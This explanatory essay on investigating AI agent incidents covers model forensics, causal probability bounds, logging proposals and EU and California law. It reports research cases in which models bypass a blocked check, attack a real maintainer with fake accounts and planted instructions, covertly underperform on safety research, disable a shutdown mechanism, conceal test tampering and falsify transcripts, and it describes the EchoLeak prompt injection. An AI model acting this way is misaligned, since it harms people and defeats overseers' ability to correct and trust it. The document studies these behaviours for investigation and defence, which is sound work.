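The parameter names explain an error, but after an incident people usually want to know something closer to a motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this kind of investigation model forensics. It distinguishes a mistake, in which the system caused harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which it knowingly violated the user's intent. Requiring a user to approve destructive commands may be enough to prevent a mistake, but a model that means to cause harm will look for a way around the rule.

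The underlying paper, *Model Incrimination*, investigates six simulated tasks in which models behave badly. In one of them, a user asks Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to add an automatic type check to a software library, add a small marker file and commit the change. The library already contains many type errors, so the new check blocks the commit. The model can either fix all the errors or violate the instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs, and its reasoning often contained remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work".

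The researchers turned each possible explanation into a prediction that they could test.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids effort | With fewer type errors, it goes around the check less often | The rate fell smoothly as the errors decreased |
| The model wrongly thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked in the third person what to do, it sometimes says not to fix them | It never said this |
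| The model knows the developer would disapprove | Given a choice of what a reviewer will check, it picks the narrow option more often after cheating | It never did this |

The first result is the strongest, because confusion about the instructions wouldn't obviously explain why the model cheated less when it had less work to do. But the post does not give the rates for the shorter lists of errors, so readers can't judge the size of the effect.

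The third result is weak evidence that the model was not misaligned. The model may have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice of review, or it may have been willing to cut a corner but not to hide it. The researchers conclude that the laziness was real and that they found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but they say they could easily be wrong. They suggest giving little weight to a failed prediction unless the same test has caught a model that does cover up its work.

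The second test assumes that a model's answer to a question reveals how it understands the situation while it is working. An investigation of a real incident gives reason to doubt this.

### Mythos 5 and the maintainer it called a persona

In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked the real maintainer of a public software project. It submitted a malicious code change, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and planted instructions to trick other people's AI coding assistants. It had referred to its targets as "personas", so the obvious explanation was that it thought they were part of the exercise.

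Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation at AISI:

1. They compacted the original transcript just before the model submitted the malicious change.
2. They edited the resulting summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, using up to 16 edits.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another system with no internet access made up realistic tool results.
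4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

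An investigator who had only asked the model questions would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between answers and behaviour, although its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A model may answer a question correctly and act differently during a long task, so Kimi's answers about the type errors are weaker evidence than they first appear.

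The experiment changed the evidence available to Mythos 5, but did not necessarily change what the model took to be true. In some runs, it still wrote that the maintainer was simulated, despite the edits. Evidence about the maintainer had little influence on the attack, while an explicit prohibition had a lot. The experiment does not show what the model would have done if it had consistently treated the maintainer as real.

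Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whichever conclusion let it continue the task. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested, including less capable ones from Anthropic. All of these arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

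The comparison between models is the better part of this argument. The maintainer was real, so we would expect most of the bad arguments to be on the other side anyway. The researchers believe the cause is training that favours completing tasks, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they didn't know how Anthropic trained the model.

### A gap without a known cause

OpenAI staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that on matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause, even though it had both the model and its training history.

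The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so the safety versions probably weren't just harder. The framing changed how much Astra achieved. But at least three explanations fit the same two rates:

- Astra was resisting research that would make AI systems easier to control.
- It objected to particular tasks on ethical grounds, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and worked badly instead of refusing.
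- Training had left it with a habit of doing worse on text that resembles safety research, without any aim behind it.

OpenAI found that the drop was associated with ethical doubts, which favours the second explanation, but the doubts could accompany the drop without causing it. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, which suggests where the behaviour came from, but a habit and an aim could both develop that way. A further test could keep the safety framing and remove whatever was ethically objectionable. If Astra then did as well as under the capabilities framing, the second explanation would look much stronger.

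Rates can't identify a motive unless competing motives predict different rates, and people can usually think of another motive that predicts the same ones. In *Position*, a paper on how researchers study human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) list four possible sources of the same outward behaviour: following an ambiguous instruction, playing a role, a learned rule of thumb such as "finish the task", and a genuine internal goal. They want researchers to match the evidence to the claim. By that standard, OpenAI's comparison supports the claim that Astra does worse under a safety framing, but it would take much more evidence to show that Astra opposes safety research.

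The benign explanations have often turned out to be right. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases of alarming behaviour that looked less sinister on closer inspection. In one case, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, apparently to preserve themselves. They stopped once the prompt made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems. The list is meant to show that benign explanations are common, so it is not a random sample.

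### When removing one cause changes nothing

Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause when another is strong enough to produce the behaviour alone. With the invented rates from the Harbour case (90% with any of the three texts, 10% with none), a context that contained both the rule and the page would give these results:

| What the examiner removes | Deletion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
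| The rule | 90% |
| The page | 90% |
| Both | 10% |

An examiner who removed only one text at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

In an earlier set of case studies in model forensics, Aditya and Gerson found a similar pattern in real runs. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. Among the company's files, the model found a legal review showing that the main client used the product to watch an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, it added a warning to the email. Changing the company's location from Myanmar to Sweden lowered this rate only slightly, to 59%. But after the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same change cut the rate from 19% to 3%.

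*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) reports that stale memories and records about the wrong person or thing can have little effect alone but a strong effect when combined with a valid lookup or a policy. Testing every combination would be thorough, but the number of combinations doubles with each added text. Ten texts give 1,024 combinations, so an investigator has to choose the likely candidates first, and the reasoning trace is a good place to look for them.

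However, the trace is a poor guide to how much each candidate cause matters. When Aditya and Gerson required Kimi K2.5 to justify its edits to the email, it mentioned protecting investors in 100% of the warnings, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%. Yet removing the ethical content had by far the largest effect of any single change, cutting the rate from 65% to 35%.

An edit can also change more than the investigator intended. In another of their cases, DeepSeek R1 found a note in which "a previous instance" of itself said it had made a test artificially easy to keep the model from being used in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed this in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee, the rate fell to 7.4%. R1 might have wanted to be consistent with its earlier self, or it might have found a note from itself more believable. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers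 counted how often R1's reasoning expressed doubt about the note. The rates were similar, at 12.2% for the earlier self and 16.6% for the employee, so doubt probably doesn't explain the difference.

In a control experiment, the previous instance had tampered with the test for fun. R1 concealed this in only 1 of 86 runs, which shows that it understood the question. Controls like this take little effort and rule out many mundane explanations.

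### Holding the output fixed

With an open-weight model, an investigator can compare probabilities directly instead of counting how often a behaviour occurs. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) takes one finished response and calculates how probable each of its tokens was under two versions of the prompt. Because the response is the same in both, random differences between runs don't affect the comparison.

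The researchers used this method to study ethical dilemmas in which the user suggests that the author of a story is in the wrong. The suggestion reduced the accuracy of a small DeepSeek model from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the researchers found that the model explicitly acknowledged it in only 113 of 500 responses. In examples from Gemma, the comparison showed changes in wording as well as in the final answer.

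An incident investigator could do something similar with a recorded command. If the model gives the exact text of the Harbour command a probability of 0.6 with the memory note and 0.02 without it, the command is 30 times as likely with the note as without it. This comparison takes only two calculations. It requires token probabilities for text the investigator supplies, and any reasoning that came before the command, because that reasoning was part of the model's context when it wrote the command. If a commercial model returns only summaries of its reasoning, the provider would have to do the calculation.

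### From rates to a single event

A customer whose mail is gone wants to know whether the page caused this deletion, not how much it raises the deletion rate. The usual measure of this is the probability of necessity (PN), which is the probability that the action would not have happened without the factor, given that both the factor and the action occurred. Rates generally don't determine PN, but they do limit the range of values it can take.

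Suppose the Kimi case is run 100 times, each with its own fixed sequence of random draws. The model goes around the check in 13 runs with the full list of type errors, and in 9 (an invented figure, since the post gives none) with a somewhat shorter list. Nobody can observe how many runs are in both groups. If all 9 are among the 13, only 4 of the 13 workarounds depended on the longer list, and PN is $4/13 \approx 0.31$. If no run is in both groups, all 13 depended on it, and PN is 1.

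Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, give the general limits:

$$\max\!\left(0, \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}\right) \;\le\; \text{PN} \;\le\; \min\!\left(1, \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

The lower limit assumes as much overlap as the rates allow, and the upper limit assumes as little.

| Event and factor | $p_1$ | $p_0$ | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's error, with the names `max` and `min` | 26/30 | 1/30 | 0.96 to 1 |
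| R1's concealment, with the note from itself | 46.9% | 7.4% | 0.84 to 1 |
| Kimi's workaround, with the longer list (illustrative $p_0$) | 13% | 9% | 0.31 to 1 |
| An item Astra failed to complete, with the safety framing | 90% | 84% | 0.07 to 0.18 |

The names were almost certainly necessary for any given one of Gemma's errors. Sampling error makes this slightly less certain. If the true rates were 70% and 17%, the unfavourable ends of the two intervals, the lower limit on the probability that the names were necessary would be about 0.76.

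The Astra figures lead to nearly the opposite conclusion. The framing had a worrying effect on average, but Astra failed most items under either framing, so anyone who blames the framing for a single failure in the safety runs will be wrong at least 82% of the time.

The lower limit reaches one half only when $p_1$ is at least twice $p_0$. An investigator relying on the rates alone therefore has to show that a factor at least doubled the rate before calling it "more likely than not" necessary.

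The limits depend on two assumptions. The first is that other influences on the action do not vary along with the factor. An experiment can ensure this because the investigator decides which runs contain the factor. In a comparison of old logs with and without a memory note, the runs with the note may differ in other ways. The second assumption is that the incident is typical of the runs the investigator repeated, with the same model, settings and remaining context. This is harder to meet after an incident, and if the investigator rebuilt the wrong context, even a precise lower limit of 0.96 is of little use.

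If we also assume that the factor never prevents the action, PN equals the lower limit exactly. This means that in any run where the agent acts without the factor, it would also have acted with it. The assumption is reasonable for many medicines and poisons. It is harder to defend for a language model, because an added sentence changes the probabilities of many tokens at once and could prevent the action in some runs.

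Testing whether each input was necessary can also miss causes. In the Harbour example with both the rule and the page, neither was necessary in most runs, because the other would have been enough, yet together they clearly explain the deletion. An investigator can still test them as a pair, for which the rates of 90% and 10% give a PN of at least 0.89.

### The same draw in a different context

If the random draw is saved, replaying the event without the factor would give a definite answer. That answer would depend on how the software turns random numbers into tokens, so the replay may not avoid these limits.

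Suppose the refund agent has three possible actions, with these invented probabilities:

| | Look up the order | Escalate | Ask a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the memory note | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Without it | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The agent had the note and escalated. If the sampler lays the actions end to end in the order of the table, the draw must have been between 0.2 and 0.5. Without the note, escalation covers 0.6 to 0.8, so no draw in that range would have led to it, and the note was certainly necessary. If the sampler puts escalation first, the draw was between 0 and 0.3, and without the note escalation covers 0 to 0.2. The agent would then have escalated anyway in two-thirds of cases, so PN is 0.33.

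Chatzi and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a different model of sampling, known as Gumbel-Max. The sampler draws a separate random number for every token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the highest total. To ask what the model would have written after a change to its input, they keep these random numbers and generate the text again. In the refund example, this method gives a PN of

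$$1 - \frac{1}{0.3}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + 3 + 5/3} \approx 0.41.$$

All three samplers choose any given action at the same rate, so no number of ordinary reruns could distinguish them. They still give 0.33, 0.41 and 1 for the same event, all within Tian and Pearl's limits of 0.33 to 1.

With Gumbel-Max sampling, a change to the input switches the choice to another token only if that token has become more likely relative to the original one. This fits most people's idea of "otherwise the same", but using Gumbel-Max is the analyst's choice unless the agent's software really sampled that way. Even when the investigator knows the real sampler, the answer may depend on the order of tokens in a list, which a person who lost their mail would not accept as a reason, so it is safer to report the limits.

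### What the investigator needs to run a test

A counterfactual test needs the saved context, a snapshot of the files the agent could read, the same model with the same settings, and stand-ins for any live services. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* treats the transcript and file snapshots as the minimum, and warns that investigators may still be unable to reproduce an incident that involved outside services. Small numerical differences between runs matter less than in an exact replay, because the test compares how often a behaviour occurs.

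The stand-ins can affect the result if the model notices them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reruns of the Mythos 5 incident because it recognised the simulation too often. In a wider set of 100 invented scenarios, Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5 in those scenarios, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the drop in attacks came from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests. The same problem could make an agent look harmless when an investigator reruns it after an incident.

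The Harbour examiner has no saved context, but testing is still worthwhile. The examiner can build all eight possible contexts and run the agent 30 times in each, for 240 runs. If each context is 100,000 tokens long, the first calls of these runs would use 24 million input tokens. Those tokens would cost $120 at the $5 per million that Karvonen and colleagues quote for Opus, and the rest of each run would add to the cost.

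The results would replace the invented rates of 90% and 10% with measured ones. If the agent almost never deleted the folder with the rule alone but usually did with the memory note, the deletion would be evidence that the note still existed after the weekend. If it deleted the folder equally often in several of the contexts, any of them could have produced the incident, and more runs would not help the examiner choose between them.

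## Proposals and laws for keeping better agent records

The Harbour examiner has to test eight possible contexts because nobody saved the real one. A developer or operator could spare the examiner most of that work by deciding in advance what to store. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a list of records that developers and deployers (the organisations that put an agent to use) should keep. They point out that public incident databases are a poor substitute because the databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions and contain no activity logs.

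### Three groups of causes

The list starts from the causes an investigator may need to tell apart. System factors come from how the developer built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, training methods, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious text, are specific to a particular use.

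Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles its task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, and give the example of a coding assistant adding payments to a website. The assistant might overlook existing code, or misunderstand subscriptions and leave out monthly billing. It might also build its own card form instead of using a safer existing one, or omit error handling. "Cognitive" is a label for these observable faults and does not imply that the model thinks like a person.

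System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to harm, so most incidents have causes in more than one group. If the handover page led the agent to delete the Harbour folder, the page was a contextual factor, and the lack of a barrier between outside text and the delete command was a system factor. The cognitive error was treating a note to the contractor's colleague as an instruction to the agent. Each cause suggests a different remedy, often for a different person to carry out.

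In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data, without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could use the public advisories to identify the email as a contextual factor and Copilot's failure to filter it as a system factor. But they could not tell from the advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

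To settle this, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the change logs for Copilot's defences. They acknowledge that the traces might not reveal the cause, but the exact prompts would let an investigator rerun the model with the email labelled as untrusted.

| Category | What developers and deployers would keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
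| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the harness, including reasoning traces, with times and identifiers | What the agent received and did |
| System documentation and access | Model version, settings, training methods, a log of changes, and a secure way for investigators to run the system | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| Tool information | Each tool's version, instructions, access rights and errors, and its state before and after use | Whether a tool failed or gave the agent too much power |

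Incident reports would contain only the records that are safe to share, and the developer would keep the rest for investigators who ask. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period, which the developer would extend if an investigation needed it, and longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

### A minimal record for one model call

Few developers will store everything on this list for every call. The OpenClaw, AgentDojo and Hugging Face cases suggest a smaller record of seven items.

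| Item | Gap it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context as sent | Which instructions, notes and documents reached the model | Which of them mattered, and any text the provider added |
| Model version | Which model to use in a rerun | Whether the provider still offers it |
| Decoder settings, with the seed if there is one | The temperature for a rerun | The random draw, if the provider does not disclose it |
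| Raw output | What the model wrote before the harness parsed it | Causes the model did not write down, and any reasoning the provider withheld |
| Tool results | What a page or database contained at the time | Whether the information was true |
| Links between identifiers and records | Which document a label such as `in-3` stands for | Whether that document influenced the action |
| File hashes | Whether a file has changed since the call | The earlier text, unless someone kept a copy |

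The exact context is the most valuable item to record. In the Harbour case, it would reduce the eight possibilities to one, and the examiner could immediately test the effects of the rule, the note and the page by removing them. The harness has to save the request after shortening files and dropping old tool results, or the record will contain text the model never received.

Only the provider can record what it adds to the model's input on its own servers. It could return a hash of the complete input with each reply, without revealing the text. If the provider later gave investigators a copy of the input, they could check it against the hash.

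File hashes are useful even when the context is available, because they also cover files that influence the harness without appearing in the prompt. A hash of `openclaw.json` from Monday would not have matched the backup stamped "Sunday", so the examiner would have known that the backup contained the wrong settings.

Ezell and colleagues ask for the first five items in some form, along with session identifiers. They don't mention file hashes or a table explaining the agent's own labels, though Yun and colleagues' experiment shows how easily an analyst guesses without such a table. The longer list from Ezell and colleagues has the advantage of including each tool's state before and after use. The examiner needs the deleted mailbox for a realistic rerun, and even a perfect record of the call at 15:20 would not restore it.

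Exact replay would also require deterministic inference, but the examiner can compare deletion rates without it.

### Enough for which question?

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, the November 2026 survey of 90 studies, concludes that whether an agent's logs are enough depends on what the investigator wants to know. The same is true of these seven items. The survey finds that the logging methods it compares commonly record inputs, outputs and timing, but much less often record reasoning and permissions, and that their records of what passes between agents are patchy. The minimal record also lacks permissions, because it includes only a hash of the settings file. An investigator would need the permissions in force at the time to determine whether the agent was allowed to delete the folder. An operator should therefore store the settings file itself, which is small. With several agents,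 the operator should also give every message an identifier that appears in both the sender's and the recipient's records.

The survey recommends finding the smallest sufficient record by experiment. Researchers would withhold one type of record at a time and see whether analysts could still answer the question. This would show which records are always necessary, which matter only for some questions, and which add nothing. Yun and colleagues did something similar with their table of labels. Until researchers test the other six items in the same way, the case for them rests on a few incidents and examples.

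### What it would cost to store

Suppose a run has 200 model calls and its context grows steadily from 20,000 to 180,000 tokens, an average of 100,000. Suppose also that a token takes up four bytes, that each call produces 1,000 tokens of reasoning that do not stay in the context, and that settings, identifiers and hashes take up 2,000 bytes per call. Saving the whole context every time would require

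$$200 \times (100{,}000 \times 4 + 1{,}000 \times 4 + 2{,}000) \approx 81 \text{ MB}.$$

Most of this is repetition, because each context contains nearly all of the previous one. The harness could store each piece of text once and keep an ordered list of the pieces in every context. If nothing is rewritten along the way, the run then needs only

$$180{,}000 \times 4 + 200 \times (4{,}000 + 2{,}000) \approx 1.9 \text{ MB}.$$

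The full copies would take up almost eight times OpenClaw's current 10 MiB limit for a session, while the version without repetition would fit easily. Compaction would add some text, and screenshots would add much more, since 200 screenshots at half a megabyte each take up 100 MB.

A company that does 1,000 such runs a day and keeps the records for six months would hold about 15 TB of full copies, or 350 GB without the repetition. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storage would cost about $300 a month for the full copies or $7 without the repetition. Keeping full copies from one run for six months would cost about a cent. The run's 20 million input tokens would cost $100 at $5 per million, before any discount for repeated text.

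The cost of storage is therefore a weak reason not to keep records, at least for text. Ezell and colleagues list it among the reasons developers delete logs early, and a provider with millions of customers would pay much more. But building the recording system, protecting the data and searching it after an incident probably cost more than storage.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and biometric identification, and Annex I covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed most of the duties for these systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the amendment's publication to 24 July and its entry into force to three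 days later.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can record events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, for logs under their control | Same dates |
| Give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request (Article 21) | Provider | Same dates |
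| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026, but see below |

Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, to change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator may find a full description of how a system worked long after the company has deleted the system's logs.

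Article 73 of the AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may file an incomplete report first, and must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule would help preserve an agent's memory and settings, but it applies to the provider, and in the Harbour case the user edited the files.

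The amendment did not postpone Article 73, which has formally applied since August 2026, but the article may have little effect before December 2027. The amended transitional rules exempt operators of high-risk systems that are already on the market when the high-risk requirements start to apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

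The duties would not have helped with most of the incidents described so far. An assistant that tidies someone's mailbox and a shop's refund agent are probably not high-risk, and the Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. But a company that adapts a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties in the table.

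That company would control its own harness's logs but not the raw reasoning on the model supplier's servers. The Act requires a written agreement with the supplier about the information and technical access the company needs to comply. The company could use this agreement to secure access to reasoning traces after an incident, though the Act does not specifically mention such traces.

### Does an "event" include the context?

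The AI Act's *Article 12* probably does not require a log of the full context. It requires systems to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after release and overseeing its operation. It does not define "event" or mention prompts. It sets detailed minimum requirements only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. Since the article mentions input data nowhere else, it is hard to interpret the general duty to record "events" as a duty to store every input.

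The article could still be read more broadly. One of its stated purposes is identifying risks, and an agent's behaviour depends so heavily on its context that a log without that context may be useless for identifying some of them. An authority could plausibly argue this about an agent that reads untrusted web pages.

A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, gives a more detailed list of what a record may contain: the model version, the configuration, the outputs, and the identification, source and type of the input data. A filename or a hash would identify an input without preserving its text, so a company could follow much of this list and still leave an investigator unable to rebuild the prompt. AESIA also mentions two draft technical standards on AI logging, which could settle the question more clearly than the Act does.

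Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which asked companies to report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a company that kept few records could comply while reporting very little.

### Two duties in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. It does not require them to log each agent run.

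Since October 2025, the state's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, including the data used in decisions as well as the results. If an agent screens job applicants, this arguably covers the context behind each decision. The retention period is longer than the AI Act's six months, and the data covered is broader than the Act's "events", but the regulations apply only to employment.

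### Private data in stored contexts

An agent that manages email takes other people's messages into its context, and those people never agreed to have them stored for an investigation. Ezell and colleagues propose limiting this exposure by redacting the logs in incident reports and giving the complete version only to investigators. Someone still has to keep the complete version, because rerunning the agent on redacted logs would test it with a different context.

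The objection is weaker for records kept on the user's own machine. OpenClaw's transcript already contains the messages and tool results, so saving the exact context mainly adds standing instructions, tool descriptions and earlier versions of memory files. The objection is much stronger for a provider that would hold millions of customers' contexts in one place, where a single break-in could expose them all.

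Storing records for less time reduces the risk, but also makes it less likely that the evidence will still exist when someone needs it. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic by default kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in those cases, and suggest strict limits on who qualifies. A reasonable compromise would be for these customers to keep their own encrypted copies, since they already have the data.

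### Secret reasoning

Providers have a commercial reason to withhold raw reasoning, because a competitor could train a model on it. This is a good argument against publishing traces or sending them to every customer, but a much weaker one against letting a few investigators read them under supervision, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Ezell and colleagues recommend this kind of on-site access, or special interfaces for investigators. The AI Act also requires authorities that obtain logs to keep them confidential.

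A more troubling objection is that using traces as evidence could make them less informative. A company that expects to pay damages because of what its model wrote has an incentive to train the model to write more innocent-looking reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues' (2025) finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. Rules on keeping traces would therefore work better if developers also had to disclose whether they had graded traces during training.

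### Records the agent can alter

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their own transcripts, so a log that the agent can edit is weak evidence. Part of the remedy is to link the records. If $r_i$ is the record of call $i$ and $H$ a hash function, the recorder calculates

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

and sends the latest value to a separate machine. Anyone who later changes record 50 of 200 also changes every hash from 50 onwards, and the final value no longer matches the copy. The copy has to be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could recalculate the whole chain.

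This protects a record only after the recorder has written it. If the agent controls the harness, it can supply false entries from the start. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* describes AgentSight, a tool that avoids this problem by recording from outside the agent's program. It captures the model's traffic where the program hands it over for encryption, and also records the agent's effects on the operating system. Outside tools usually capture less of what the agent was doing and why, and the survey finds that few systems combine records from inside and outside the program.

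An agent with administrator access might also be able to switch off a monitor on the same machine. The provider's copy of the request is harder for the agent to reach, and a mismatch between that copy and the harness's log would reveal that the log had been falsified.
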